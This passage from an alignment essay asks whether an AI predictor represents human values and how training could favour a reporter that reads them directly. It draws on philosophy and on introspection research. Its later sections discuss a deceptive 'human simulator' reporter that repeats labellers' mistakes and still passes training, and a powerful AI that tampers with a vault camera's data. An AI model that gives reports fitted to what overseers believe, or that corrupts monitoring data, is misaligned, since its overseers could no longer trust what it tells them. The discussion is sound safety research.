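A realist about values holds that the nurse's values are part of how she works, and that a good enough predictor must represent them whether or not anyone recognises them. *Alignment By Default* argues for this using an imagined simulation of every molecule in a person. The simulation contains the person's values, just as a molecular simulation of a forest contains its trees, though finding either would be hard. Real predictors can't track every molecule, so they have to summarise. Wentworth expects a good summary of a person to include their values, much as a good summary of a tree includes its branching pattern.

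Some idea of what the structure might look like comes from de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, who treats values as psychological facts. People can predict the values of strangers on subjects the strangers have never faced. Hardly anyone has met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but we can be confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight, because a scorpion threatens things the cousin surely cares about, such as health. On this account, the value of an outcome *o* to a person is

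*V*(*o*) = *r*(*o*) + Σ Impact(*o*, *x*ᵢ).

Here *r*(*o*) is what *o* is worth to her in itself, and Impact(*o*, *x*ᵢ) is how much *o* changes the expected value of some further outcome *x*ᵢ, given her beliefs. Suppose Miriam values having flu at −10 and not having it at 0, and believes that vaccination cuts her risk from 20 per cent to 5 per cent. If vaccination is worth nothing to her in itself, its total value to her is −0.5 − (−2) = 1.5. If she came to believe that the vaccine was useless, that value would fall to zero and she should stop getting it, whereas someone who got it every autumn out of habit would continue.

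A predictor that has to forecast what people do after they learn something new could therefore save computation by storing their beliefs and a few basic values, and working out the rest. A realist can then reply that the anti-rational twin is the same machinery with its labels reversed, and that to "want" a state is our term for having such machinery steer towards it.

Whether models predict people's behaviour by representing their preferences is an empirical question. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that uses "alien principles about memes and sociology" without representing any individual's preferences. One could still translate those principles into statements about a person, but the translation might be so complicated that training would first find a reporter that imitates its human labellers.

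Wentworth also later qualified the claim, explaining that he had meant the inputs to human values, the things people care about. He gave at least an 85 per cent chance that these are natural concepts, but was less sure about values themselves, partly because they can differ widely between cultures. A predictor might therefore have a clear variable for patients' welfare but no equally clear one for how much the nurse cares about it. A reporter could then correctly say what she cares about but have no single quantity to read for how much she cares.

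*Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, a later essay that Wentworth co-wrote, gives a weaker sense in which values are real. Harry Potter doesn't exist, but anyone trying to predict the text of the books would struggle without the idea of him. Likewise, a person's values are real to the extent that the reward signals in her brain can be summed up compactly as coming from one consistent valuation. On this view, people can be wrong about their own values. Someone who thinks he values power may find, when he has the chance to gain it, that he is squeamish about stepping on others, and realise that he always would have been. The essay grants that the signals might not fit any such summary, in which case the sceptic would be right. Our predictor also has access to those signals only through their effects on what people do and say, which makes its task harder.

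*Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) hypothesizes that values are mostly social constructions, which exist in the brain as webs of associations between words and are only loosely connected to innate drives. If this is right, the nurse's values are already in something like the terms people use to talk about them, so translation should be easy. But it should also be harder to tell the variable for her values from the variable for what people say about them.

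If the realists are right, everybody can be wrong about whether the nurse values her patients' welfare, including the nurse herself. A direct translator has most to offer under this view, and Wentworth's research still relies on something close to it. The 2025 update to *The Plan* proposes searching an AI's internal concepts for a good target, once researchers understand agency and abstraction well enough to recognise one.

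### Values as the best reading of a person

Other philosophers deny that there is a further fact behind our best interpretation of someone. Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, supposes that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and asks how those facts determine what Karl believes, desires and means. He wants to know what makes it true that Karl desires one thing and not another, rather than how we could find out. He answers that common sense contains a theory of persons, which implicitly defines words like "desire". Karl's desires are whatever fits both that theory's principles and the other facts about him.

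Two of Lewis's six principles bear directly on the nurse. The Rationalization Principle requires that a person's beliefs and desires give good reasons for what he does. The Principle of Charity requires us to represent him as believing and desiring what we think he ought to, given his evidence and upbringing. Roughly, some common set of basic values should produce both our desires, given our beliefs, and his desires, given his beliefs.

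These principles rule out cases that simplicity could not. Rationalization rules out the anti-rational twin, because her desires are reasons to do the opposite of what she does. It doesn't rule out the nurse who wants exactly what she does at each moment, but Charity does, because no basic values that we might share with her would produce such desires. Mindermann and Armstrong regard these principles as extra assumptions that no observation could support. Lewis would say that they are part of what "desire" means, and that anyone who credits the nurse with a lifelong passion for management that she always acts against is no longer talking about desire.

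Lewis accepts that the principles don't always determine what a person believes and desires. When no set of beliefs and desires fits all the principles, several compromises may do equally well, and he suggests "the confused desires of a compulsive thief" as an example. But he doesn't believe that two different sets could both fit perfectly. If someone proved that they could, he would conclude that we had overlooked a principle. He presents this as a creed, without argument. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis adds that he had put the problem too individualistically, by treating Karl apart from others of his kind. Facts about other people may therefore help determine what the nurse wants.

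Taking Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance* towards something means treating it as having beliefs and desires because this is a good way to predict it. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, by Armstrong, contrasts this with a "preference stance", which we take to find out what people want so that we can give it to them. Training rewards a predictor for predicting behaviour well, which is the purpose of Dennett's stance, but not for dividing each person up in the way that would best help somebody satisfy their preferences.

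Some philosophers go further than Lewis. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, the thesis of indeterminacy is that there can never be a single correct way to determine what a person means and believes. If the thesis also holds for desires, a reporter would have several equally good answers about what a person wants.

Psychologists have a different reason to doubt that there is always a fact about a person's values for the reporter to translate. Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein argued that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it. In their best-known experiments, many people chose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over a bet with a small chance of a large one, and then demanded a higher price to part with the second bet. Mindermann and Armstrong cite evidence that people's assessments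 of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

If the nurse has no settled preference between better pay and shorter hours until somebody asks her, there is no earlier preference for the predictor to represent. There are still facts about how she would answer each version of the question, and a good predictor will represent them. An honest report of her values would be that her answer depends on how she is asked. But if every training label gives a single answer, training will penalise that report.

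Labellers can still be wrong on the interpretive view, because the best reading of a person has to fit everything about her and a labeller has only *o*. Dana's dinner companions misread her by their own standards, and would presumably agree if they saw her bank records. So even on this view, a translator could outperform a simulator, as long as the predictor has facts that the labellers lack.

### Shared judgment as the missing assumption

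People constantly infer what others want, and their inferences often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. They call these *normative assumptions* because the assumptions concern which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational.

*Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, illustrates the idea with a spelling bee. A contestant asked to spell "normative" begins "N, O, A", swears, calls himself an idiot, goes red and looks at his feet. Everyone watching knows that he wanted to get it right. His behaviour alone doesn't prove it, since some planner would make a man who wanted to be humiliated do the same things. The audience assumes that shame and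 regret are evidence about what someone wanted. Given that assumption, simplicity becomes useful again, because it is simpler to suppose that shame means much the same thing on most occasions than to interpret each occasion separately.

Armstrong later proposed the more general assumption that one human's model of another's preferences and rationality is evidence about what those preferences are. He reasons that people judge others with much the same mental equipment they use on themselves, so their judgments tend to agree. If someone turns red, shouts at you and punches you, then you, the onlookers and the attacker will probably all say he was angry.

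On this view, value labels supply the assumption that behaviour lacks, so a reporter that learns to imitate labellers learns something it needs. But labellers contribute both their standards for interpreting people (*L*) and the little they have seen of the particular person (*o*). Armstrong's argument supports keeping *L* but not *o*. A reporter that applied the dinner guests' standards to Dana's private gifts as well would conclude that the audience matters more. Unfortunately, the training labels only show *L* applied to *o*.

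The labellers' standards also vary. Mindermann and Armstrong cite Joan Miller's finding that, when explaining the same behaviour, Americans tend to stress the person's character and Indians the circumstances. If both groups saw all of Dana's records, one might still call her vain while the other might say that fundraising dinners put pressure on people. Even one person's standards can change. Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people which choice was rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles, then argued for one of the answers, and some people changed their minds.

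If a person's values are whatever well-informed judges take them to be, a reporter has a clear target when the judges agree, but when they disagree there is no answer until somebody decides whose judgment counts. A realist would object that the judges could agree and still be wrong, since people might all share a mistaken theory of what moves them.

### When the strongest motive is unwelcome

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an addict who wants a drug and also wants not to want it. Frankfurt called the second want a *second-order desire*, a desire about one's own desires. The craving is a *driver of behaviour* because it causes the addict's choices, but it isn't an *endorsed value* because on reflection he would not want it to guide them.

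A predictor trained on an addict's behaviour will represent his craving in detail, because the craving explains where he goes, what he spends and whom he lies to. His wish to be free of it explains much less, perhaps a few visits to a clinic and some of what he says late at night. If asked what he values most, a perfect direct translator might find the variable that most affects his choices and answer "the drug". That answer would accurately report what the predictor contains, but it would be a terrible instruction for an assistant. A human simulator trained on his family's answers might do better, because they know he hates being addicted.

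A model may predict behaviour accurately without representing the person's endorsed values very well. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model that represents this person as enjoying boring tasks will be right 99 per cent of the time. A model that includes the goal could be right every time, but a few small errors elsewhere would give it a lower score.

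Second-order desires affect behaviour. People throw away their cigarettes or give a friend their bank card to look after, and a predictor has to account for these actions. But a second-order desire is not always a value the person endorses. Someone brought up to be ashamed of a harmless pleasure may want not to want it, then decide on reflection to drop the shame and keep the pleasure.

The Harry Potter essay tries to deal with cravings by treating a drug rush as faulty evidence about a person's values, just as a viewer who sees half of a television screen turn blue blames the television and not the thing being shown. A reader replied that some people say they love the drug and plan to take it again. In the reader's view, whether a craving feels like an intrusion depends on whether the person likes the idea of themselves pursuing it, which social pressure can influence. If so, we can't first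 identify the faulty signals and then use the rest to discover what someone endorses, because calling a signal faulty already involves judging what they endorse.

False beliefs cause a similar problem. De Font-Reaulx describes a person who values smoking only because he wrongly believes it has almost no effect on his health. The paper leaves open whether an AI should help him to smoke. A predictor may be able to forecast that he would quit if he learned the truth. But to say what he would endorse on reflection, we must first specify which facts he learns, who tells him and how long he thinks about it. If different kinds of reflection would lead him to different conclusions, there is no single answer for a translator to find.

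### Value words as poor concepts

Christiano and colleagues would have an AI blame miasma for an illness only when the usual cause of such illness is present, and we can treat "generous" in the same way. People use the word to explain why someone keeps giving in many different circumstances. Omar has some trait that makes him do this, so the word fits him. Dana gives in the same way at dinners, but mostly because she has an audience, so a reporter should not call her generous on the basis of those dinners, even though the guests would.

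In harder cases, the ordinary use of "generous" doesn't determine how generous someone is. Suppose Dana gives anonymously but hopes that someone will find out, or gives freely for a year after being publicly thanked. A confident answer from the reporter about how generous she is would go beyond anything the predictor or the meaning of the word could support.

Christiano and colleagues recommend asking about causes in such cases. If an AI assembles a strawberry from scratch, it may be unclear whether the result counts as a strawberry, but it is quite clear that it did not grow on a strawberry plant. Likewise, "Would the nurse take the promotion if it involved no confrontations?" has a definite answer, or at least a definite probability, on every view of values. So does "How often would Dana give if nobody could find out?" Questions about what a person values fare differently from one view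 to the next:

| What values are | When a value question has an answer | Could every labeller be wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Structure in the head | When something in the person does the work of a value | Yes, even with all the other facts |
| The best reading of a person | When all the best readings agree | Yes, if they lack facts or read them badly |
| Preferences constructed on request | When we specify how someone asks | Yes, about what the person would answer |
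| What shared human judgment supports | When well-informed judges agree | Yes, but only if they lack facts |

On all of these views, Dana's private gifts count as evidence, so the dinner guests are wrong that need moves her more than an audience does. The views differ about the nurse, who may stay for her patients or to avoid a fight. A realist can insist that one answer is right even if people never agree on it, while for Lewis she may be like the compulsive thief, with two descriptions that fit her equally well. In that case, the most accurate value report would give both descriptions, along with the forecast that she would take a job with no patients if it involved no confrontations.

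## How often do people misjudge what drives behaviour, their own or another's?

When we compared the two reporters on 1,000 labels, we made up the assumption that labellers predictably misjudge one person in ten. The accuracy of real labels would depend on how well people judge what drives other people's behaviour. It would also depend on how well they judge what drives their own, because the obvious way to avoid the dinner guests' mistake is to ask Dana. Psychologists have studied both abilities for decades, mostly by comparing the reasons people give with causes that experiments can establish.

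### Explaining oneself as a stranger would

Much of the debate goes back to Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), which argues that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments and choices. The evidence comes largely from experiments in which researchers changed one feature of a situation, measured its effect on behaviour, and asked people what had influenced them.

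Bibb Latané and John Darley, for example, had found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when more bystanders are present. They asked their subjects about this in every way they could think of, but the subjects kept denying that the other people had made any difference. People who only heard the experiments described also predicted that bystanders would make no difference. Latané and Darley's subjects overlooked the effect of an audience on themselves, much as Dana's dinner guests overlook its effect on Dana.

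In a much older experiment, Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. One solution is to attach a weight to a cord and swing it like a pendulum. People who were stuck usually thought of this within 45 seconds of seeing Maier casually set a cord moving, but fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even when he pressed them. Some had also watched him twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had shown to be useless. They all said the twirling had helped them and the moving cord had not.

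Nisbett and Wilson added small studies of their own. In one, 52 shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row and chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. People also reported influences that weren't there. In another study, students watched a film while a power saw ran outside the room, and 55 per cent said the noise had lowered their ratings of the film, but it had made no detectable difference.

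These studies don't show how often people are wrong in everyday life, because Nisbett and Wilson picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. (They admit that they were no better than their subjects at guessing what would have an effect.) The studies show more about what kind of mistake people make.

The best evidence on this comes from an experiment that Nisbett ran with Nancy Bellows. Women read a long file about an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. Versions of the file differed in five details, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk or been in a serious car accident. The readers judged the applicant on four qualities and said how much each detail had affected each judgment. Outsiders who never saw the file said how they thought such details would affect their own judgments.

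The table gives correlations, which are 1 when two sets of figures rise and fall exactly in step and 0 when they show no such pattern.

| Judgment of the applicant | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses | Readers' reports and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| How much the reader liked her | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

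The readers explained their judgments of intelligence very accurately, but so did the outsiders, whose guesses correlated 0.98 with the actual effects. On the other three judgments, both groups were about equally wrong. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that the readers, like the outsiders, were asking themselves what would plausibly lead someone to like an applicant, rather than remembering how they had reached their judgments. Similarly, a man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may simply know that this is why people enjoy parties. His only advantage over an onlooker is that he can check whether anyone he strongly dislikes was there.

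In our notation for reporters, such a person answers from something close to *H*(*o*), where he is also the person observed. If Dana explains her own giving this way, a reporter trained on her labels will imitate an onlooker's guess. The mistakes are also predictable. Nisbett and Wilson call them "regular and systematic", and the outsiders reproduced them from one-line descriptions of the details. A good predictor of people should be able to reproduce them too, and training rewards a reporter for imitating its labellers only when their mistakes are predictable.

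Beauvois and Cambon (1997), in *On-line versus memory-based orientations and self-report validity*, repeated part of the experiment with 96 business students. They told half of the students to form an overall impression of the applicant and the other half to memorise as many details as they could. The correlation between reported and actual effects was 0.25 among students forming an impression and 0.97 among those memorising details.

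The memorisers don't seem to have had better insight, since both groups gave much the same explanations (their reports correlated 0.85). The groups differed in how they had reached their judgments. Beauvois and Cambon suggest that the memorisers drew few conclusions as they read, so when they had to judge the applicant they applied the common theories about what such details mean. Those theories were therefore true of how they judged. The other students had reacted to the details as they read, sometimes in ways the theories don't cover, such as finding the applicant nicer for having spilled her coffee.

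The study is small, and each correlation is based on only 12 pairs of averages. But it shows how labels like those for Dana and Omar could arise even when people label themselves. The two groups of students gave nearly the same reports, which were right for one group and mostly wrong for the other.

### Were the experiments fair?

Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on perception of cognitive processes*, object that Nisbett and Wilson state their thesis in a way that no evidence could refute and never define the mental processes that people supposedly can't report. They also argue that the experiments define causes in a way that prevents participants from observing them. The effect of the spilled coffee, for example, is a difference between two groups of readers, and no reader belonged to both. A reader could remember every thought she had and still not know how she would have judged the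 applicant without the spill.

This is a good defence of introspection but not of the labels. A question such as "How often would Dana give if nobody could find out?" also concerns circumstances the labeller may never have been in. A wrong answer from her misleads the reporter whether she lacks insight into her own mind or never had the chance to make the comparison.

Smith and Miller's statistical objection is more damaging. They argue that some of the studies used inappropriate tests, and that a proper analysis of the data from the applicant experiment gives clear evidence that the readers did have access to their own mental processes. The original correlations are fragile because each compares only five pairs of averages, one for each detail in the file. Averages can also hide differences between individuals. If spilled coffee made half of the readers like the applicant more and the other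 half like her less, the average effect would be close to zero, and all the readers who correctly reported their reactions would look mistaken.

*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) questions the comparison with outsiders, because people who agree with an outsider may still have reached their answer differently. Two people can agree on the time, for example, when one has looked at a clock and the other at the sun. The paper also argues that participants may have responded to what they thought the experimenters wanted. Similarly, Nisbett and Wilson concede that shoppers in the stocking study may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

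Refining the comparison with outsiders did not settle the matter. The psychologist Peter White concluded in 1987 that the original thesis was untestable. He also concluded that tests of a weaker version, that information about what went on in people's minds doesn't make their explanations more accurate, had been inconclusive. In the same year, *A constructive replication of White's alleged refutation of Nisbett and Wilson* (1987) reanalysed White's data and found no sign that people explain themselves better when they remember more of the process. When White reviewed the debate again in 1988, ten years after it began, it had largely stalled.

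Someone collecting labels can leave the question of introspection open. Training depends on how accurate the labels are and whether their errors follow a pattern, and researchers can measure both more directly than they can measure introspection.

### Stated weights and fitted weights

In one method, called *policy capturing*, researchers collect many judgments from one person and fit a formula that shows how much weight each piece of information carried. The formula for Dana's giving is of this kind, with a weight of 1 on need and 3 on an audience. The researchers then ask the person to state the weights and compare the answers with the formula.

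Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed such studies in 1971. Most of the participants were clinical psychologists diagnosing patients from personality tests, or stockbrokers assessing shares. Slovic and Lichtenstein concluded that people had poor insight into their own weights. Nisbett and Wilson were more impressed that almost all the studies had found at least some agreement between stated and fitted weights. This was nearly the only evidence of accuracy they could find, and they attributed the agreement to training. A stockbroker has learned how much weight to give a company's earnings, and could state that weight before assessing any shares. Nisbett and Wilson proposed checking whether the weights a broker states for himself predict his judgments any better than the weights he attributes to another broker do.

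Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) ran a modern version of this test in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, and researchers have since adapted it to language models. Each participant made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films to watch. The options differed in nine attributes, such as the size of a home or the quality of a film's plot. Participants then said how much weight they had given each attribute. Earlier studies had assumed that everybody weighs up all the information and adds it together. Morris and colleagues also fitted models of common shortcuts, such as deciding on one attribute alone, and found that only 40 per cent of participants had weighed everything up.

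The correlation between a participant's stated and fitted weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. About half the participants in the studies of homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but leaving them out lowered the averages only to 0.75 and 0.82. People were worse at describing the shortcuts they had used, with between 35 and 47 per cent identifying the right combination, against about 17 per cent by chance.

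Morris and colleagues also showed each participant's choices to a stranger, who earned more money for estimating the weights more accurately. The participants had no such incentive but still did better. The strangers' average correlation was about 0.63 for homes and about 0.32 for films, compared with 0.80 and 0.57 for the participants. Strangers who resembled the participant in traits such as age and background did no better than others.

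Nisbett and Wilson could have predicted that people would be fairly accurate here, since they expected accurate reports when the real causes are noticeable and plausible, as the size of a home is. But their theory also implies that onlookers should do just as well, and the onlookers did clearly worse even after seeing all the choices. This is good evidence that people know something about their own choices that they can't work out from watching themselves or from common theories.

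The conditions favoured accurate reports, however. The researchers had told participants beforehand to pay attention to how they were choosing. They also supplied the list of attributes, and nobody would be embarrassed to admit that kitchen quality mattered to them. The list included nothing like the stockings' position on the table or Dana's audience. The study suggests that people can say which of their acceptable reasons mattered most, but it didn't test how readily they report a cause they would never have thought to list.

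A correlation doesn't show whether the remaining errors follow a pattern. Accuracy ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance, and none of the many traits the researchers measured, including reasoning ability and self-reported insight, reliably predicted who would do well. The errors therefore look less predictable than those in the applicant experiment. But a predictor trained on years of someone's behaviour would have more information than the questionnaires provided, so it might find a pattern the researchers did not.

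### Reasons for a choice nobody made

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and two colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. Sometimes they then asked people to explain their choice, and on some of these occasions they used a card trick to swap the chosen face for the other one. Across all versions of the experiment, people noticed no more than 26 per cent of the swaps. When they didn't notice, they explained why they preferred a face they had just turned down. The researchers call this *choice blindness*.

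In a follow-up, *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) compared explanations of real choices with explanations of swapped ones. They collected new explanations from 80 people and discarded the swaps that people noticed, which left 228 explanations of real choices and 163 of swapped ones. They compared the words people used and ran a statistical analysis of meaning, but found very few differences. In the 2005 study, independent raters had found explanations of swapped choices just as certain, specific and emotional as explanations of real ones.

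The swap changes what the person can see, *o*, but not what caused the original choice. People's explanations matched what they saw. Such errors are broadly predictable, because anyone who knows which photograph the person is looking at can guess that they will find something to like about it. The results also suggest that we can't remove such errors from a set of labels by keeping only the labels that sound confident or detailed.

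True and invented reasons may sound alike, so the choice blindness experiments don't show that people invent their reasons for ordinary choices. The stakes were also low. In the follow-up, participants had four seconds to choose between two strangers' faces, whereas our nurse would notice if someone said she had accepted the promotion she turned down. Choice blindness is therefore better evidence about small, quick preferences than about the choices that matter most for a value report.

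### Ratings that change from one day to the next

Many value labels are ratings of how good or harmful something is. A simple test of a rating is whether the same person gives the same rating when asked again. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applied tests of this kind to PRISM, in which people scored chatbots' replies, and PluriHarms, in which people scored from 0 to 100 how harmful various requests to a chatbot are.

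One person in PRISM rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100. One person in PluriHarms gave 100 to a request for steps to override the boron controls of a nuclear reactor, and 0 to a request for much the same thing in different words. Ghafouri and colleagues looked at 281 cases where someone rated two requests that differed only in wording. The two scores were within 15 points of each other in 71 per cent of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17 per cent.

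The scores for "Hello" are probably just noise, since hardly anyone has a view about such a reply. The effect of wording is harder to classify. If one wording makes most people more lenient, the error is predictable. If it makes some people more lenient and others stricter, the errors will largely cancel out. We can't tell from the size of the differences which happened.

Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistent people tend to underrate harm. They sorted the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and measured how much each person's scores varied within a theme, compared with a random selection of that person's scores. The half whose scores varied more rated requests as less harmful, by 13 points on average. According to the paper, leaving these people out changes the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of requests.

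The 18.6 per cent figure comes from an analysis of small panels and isn't the share of labels that were wrong. The paper's appendix describes simulated panels of five people, in which 17 verdicts changed when only the steadier half of the group could vote and 11 changed when only the other half could. The appendix doesn't show how to get from these counts to that figure. Any two halves of a group would probably disagree about some borderline requests anyway.

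The measure of inconsistency is also questionable. Someone who thinks some requests about privacy are harmless and others terrible will give widely varying scores within that theme, even if she would give the same scores again next week. She may be drawing finer distinctions than a person who rates them all at 90. The data also don't show that the stricter half is right. The two halves may have different values, in which case removing one would exclude its opinion.

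Still, the 13-point gap matters for training a reporter. Demographic, political and psychological measures explained almost none of the variation in consistency, so questionnaires couldn't identify the less consistent people. But a predictor that had seen a person's earlier ratings could learn that this person tends to be lenient. A simulator could then reproduce the leniency whether it was a mistake or a conviction.

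### What each labeller would teach a simulator

Strangers tend to give the standard explanation for what they see. A simulator trained on their labels would produce the same explanation as the dinner guests, that Dana gives because the need is great. Strangers judge better when they have better evidence, as the experiment with homes shows, but their theories still influence their judgements. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that an 18-year-old would correctly say that a loud band made a party more enjoyable, but that an observer from another subculture, with different ideas about parties, could easily get this wrong. A simulator's answer about the same teenager might therefore depend on who had labelled other teenagers.

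Friends judge some of a person's traits better than the person does, but not all of them. In 2010 the psychologist Simine Vazire compared people's ratings of their own personalities with ratings by friends and strangers, using behaviour in laboratory tests as the standard. People were the best judges of their own anxiety, which others can't easily see. Friends were the best judges of traits such as intelligence, perhaps because people find it hard to be objective about their own. The study tested traits rather than motives, but if motives are similar, the nurse's sister might easily miss the nurse's dread of confrontation yet judge her competence better than the nurse does herself. A simulator trained on friends' labels would then be reliable about what friends can see, but would describe hidden fears as something more visible, such as devotion to patients.

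Experts may make the opposite mistake. Morris and colleagues described their study of homes to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict how accurate the participants had been. On average, they predicted a correlation of 0.44, but the true figures were 0.80 and 0.86. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody went higher. They were predicting the accuracy of a group rather than judging one person's motives, but experts who underrate self-knowledge so consistently might also be too quick to dismiss what a particular person tells them. A simulator trained on their labels could wrongly label Omar's giving as done for show, even though he gives for exactly the reason he says he does.

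If the labels come from another model that learned about people mainly from what they write, that model would presumably have absorbed the common theories about why people act. It would also lack the man's private list of enemies, unless somebody had written it down. A simulator trained on its labels would probably answer much like one trained on strangers' labels.

For ordinary choices between options with familiar merits, the person who made the choice is the best labeller we have evidence for. Asking soon afterwards probably helps. Nisbett and Wilson expect explanations to become more stereotyped with time, as people forget the details and fall back on general theories. They also describe an experiment in which people wrote an essay against their own views, changed their opinions, and then reported that they had held the new opinions a week earlier. If Dana's reasons for giving change,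 her account of why she used to give may describe why she gives now.

Even if we ask Dana straight after a dinner, she may leave out the audience, as Latané and Darley's subjects did. A simulator trained on many people's accounts of themselves could then be right about which causes she prefers and how much she worries about money, but still predict that she would give just as often if nobody were watching.

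## Which labels and training targets could favour reading the predictor?

Every kind of labeller makes predictable mistakes about some people. Switching to another kind changes which mistakes a human simulator copies, but training still favours a simulator for the same reason. Researchers have therefore proposed changing the training itself. Most of these proposals aim to supply labels that an onlooker could not have produced or to correct for what the labeller did not know, though one uses no labels.

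### Training only on the sure cases

The first plan for the vault was to label only the cases that people can judge with confidence. With donors, this would mean leaving out everyone the labellers have seen only with other people around. The two reporters would then do equally well on the remaining labels, as they did when we deleted the predictable mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues still want accurate labels, and they suggest several ways to limit errors. One is to stop penalising the reporter for every departure from the label. Researchers would generate a second answer to each question and penalise the first only if a person finds it unambiguously worse. A reporter that called Dana "fond of applause" would then not be penalised just because a labeller had written "keen to be seen giving". This removes one reason to learn labellers' phrasing. It does not help when labellers are confidently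 wrong, since the dinner guests would find "an audience" unambiguously worse than "need".

They also suggest looking for labels with an unusually large effect. Researchers can use influence functions to estimate how much each training example changes a model's later answers. If a few bad labels are enough to make training favour the simulator, this technique might find them, and someone could check or remove them. That might well work if only three people in 1,000 were like Dana. But if 100 are, and the labellers make the same mistake about all of them, no single label has much influence.

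Learning from fewer labels would help too. A reporter that needs only 10,000 labels can tolerate any error rate well below one in 10,000. But a reporter can learn quickly by reusing the predictor's computations, and a predictor of people already models how labellers think. Christiano and colleagues therefore rule out that shortcut and expect that an honest reporter may need a lot of data.

With values, it is also hard to know which cases we can be sure of. The labellers' confidence is a poor guide, since people who explained a choice they had not made sounded as certain as people who explained a real one. We could leave out the donors whom labellers had seen only in company because we already knew that an audience matters. Nobody in the stocking experiment suspected that position on the table mattered, so a careful researcher would have kept all those shoppers as easy cases. Easy cases also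 tend to be people like Omar, whose motives are what they seem, and a reporter trained on such people gets no examples where the onlooker's explanation is wrong.

### Labels from whoever arranged the cause

A trusted operator who tampers with the vault on purpose can label cases that would fool an onlooker. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of weaknesses 7, 9 and 42, and exploits number 9. An onlooker checks numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong, and concludes that there was no tampering. The operator labels the case as tampering, so a reporter that imitates onlookers gets it wrong and a direct translator gets it right.

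Christiano and colleagues then describe a bad reporter that these labels would not rule out. It imitates a more diligent person, who checks for all 100 weaknesses. This reporter misses the operator's tampering only when the predictor has missed it too, and the translator is also wrong in those cases, so none of the labels favour the translator. The two reporters give different answers later, when a powerful AI finds an attack that depends on physics unknown to people, such as a harmless-looking pattern of memory use that corrupts the camera's data.

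Researchers can arrange a participant's motives, which nobody did for Dana. In the 1970s the economist Vernon Smith set out a method for this called *induced value*, now standard in experimental economics. In a market experiment, the researcher gives each buyer a private card listing the sum the researcher will pay for a unit of some worthless good. A buyer whose card lists $5 has a reason to buy at any price below $5, and the researcher knows that reason because they supplied it.

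We could use the method to make an imitation Dana. A participant plays a game in which she loses 2 tokens whenever she gives to a cause, but earns back 1 token if the cause is in great need and 3 if other players are watching. These payments match the weights in Dana's log-odds. Giving earns the participant 1 or 2 tokens when others watch and costs her 1 or 2 when they don't. The other players, who see only the rounds they watch, will probably think she cares about the causes. The researcher, who knows the payments, can correctly label the case "an audience".

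A reporter that imitates the other players will get this label wrong. But the predictor must represent the payment rule to forecast her choices, so a reporter can match every label from the experiment by inferring her instructions. Outside the laboratory, where there are no instructions, the same reporter can repeat what dinner guests think. This two-part rule fits every label in a training set that mixes laboratory labels with ordinary ones.

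Perhaps training would instead produce a reporter that imitates a good researcher, who always asks whether people are performing for an audience. That would be an improvement, because the reporter would answer correctly if it had Dana's bank records, and if it had only the dinners, it would report that it couldn't tell her from Omar. It would still fail on any motive that no researcher has a concept of, as the diligent onlooker fails on unknown physics.

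An assigned incentive also may not be enough like a value. Smith's method is meant to keep participants' own values from mattering, and it works only if they want more money and care about it more than anything else at stake in the experiment. In de Font-Reaulx's terms, our participant doesn't value giving while watched in itself, but only because she believes it earns tokens. If the researcher tells her that the payments have ended, she has no reason left to prefer an audience, whereas an announcement would not end Dana's liking for one. A reporter trained on such experiments might therefore learn to read the part of the predictor that represents people's beliefs about payments, which may be the wrong part for Dana. The experiments also contain nothing like an addict's craving, because nobody is ashamed of wanting the tokens.

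Researchers could avoid some of this by changing people's circumstances but not their motives. A charity might tell a random half of its donors that it will publish their names. Comparing the two halves would show how much publicity changes giving, without anyone having to judge the donors' character. Such experiments could supply sound labels for questions like "How often would donors give if nobody could find out?" The labels would mostly describe groups, since measuring the effect on Dana alone would take many trials with her. The experiments also couldn't show whether she approves of being moved by publicity.

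### Labellers with better information

If labellers know too little, AI systems might teach them more. In one proposal, called debate, two systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. In another, called iterated amplification, systems split a hard question into parts small enough for people to check. Nobody has shown that such methods can be made safe and reliable, but Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that they can, and ask whether a bad reporter would still get through training.

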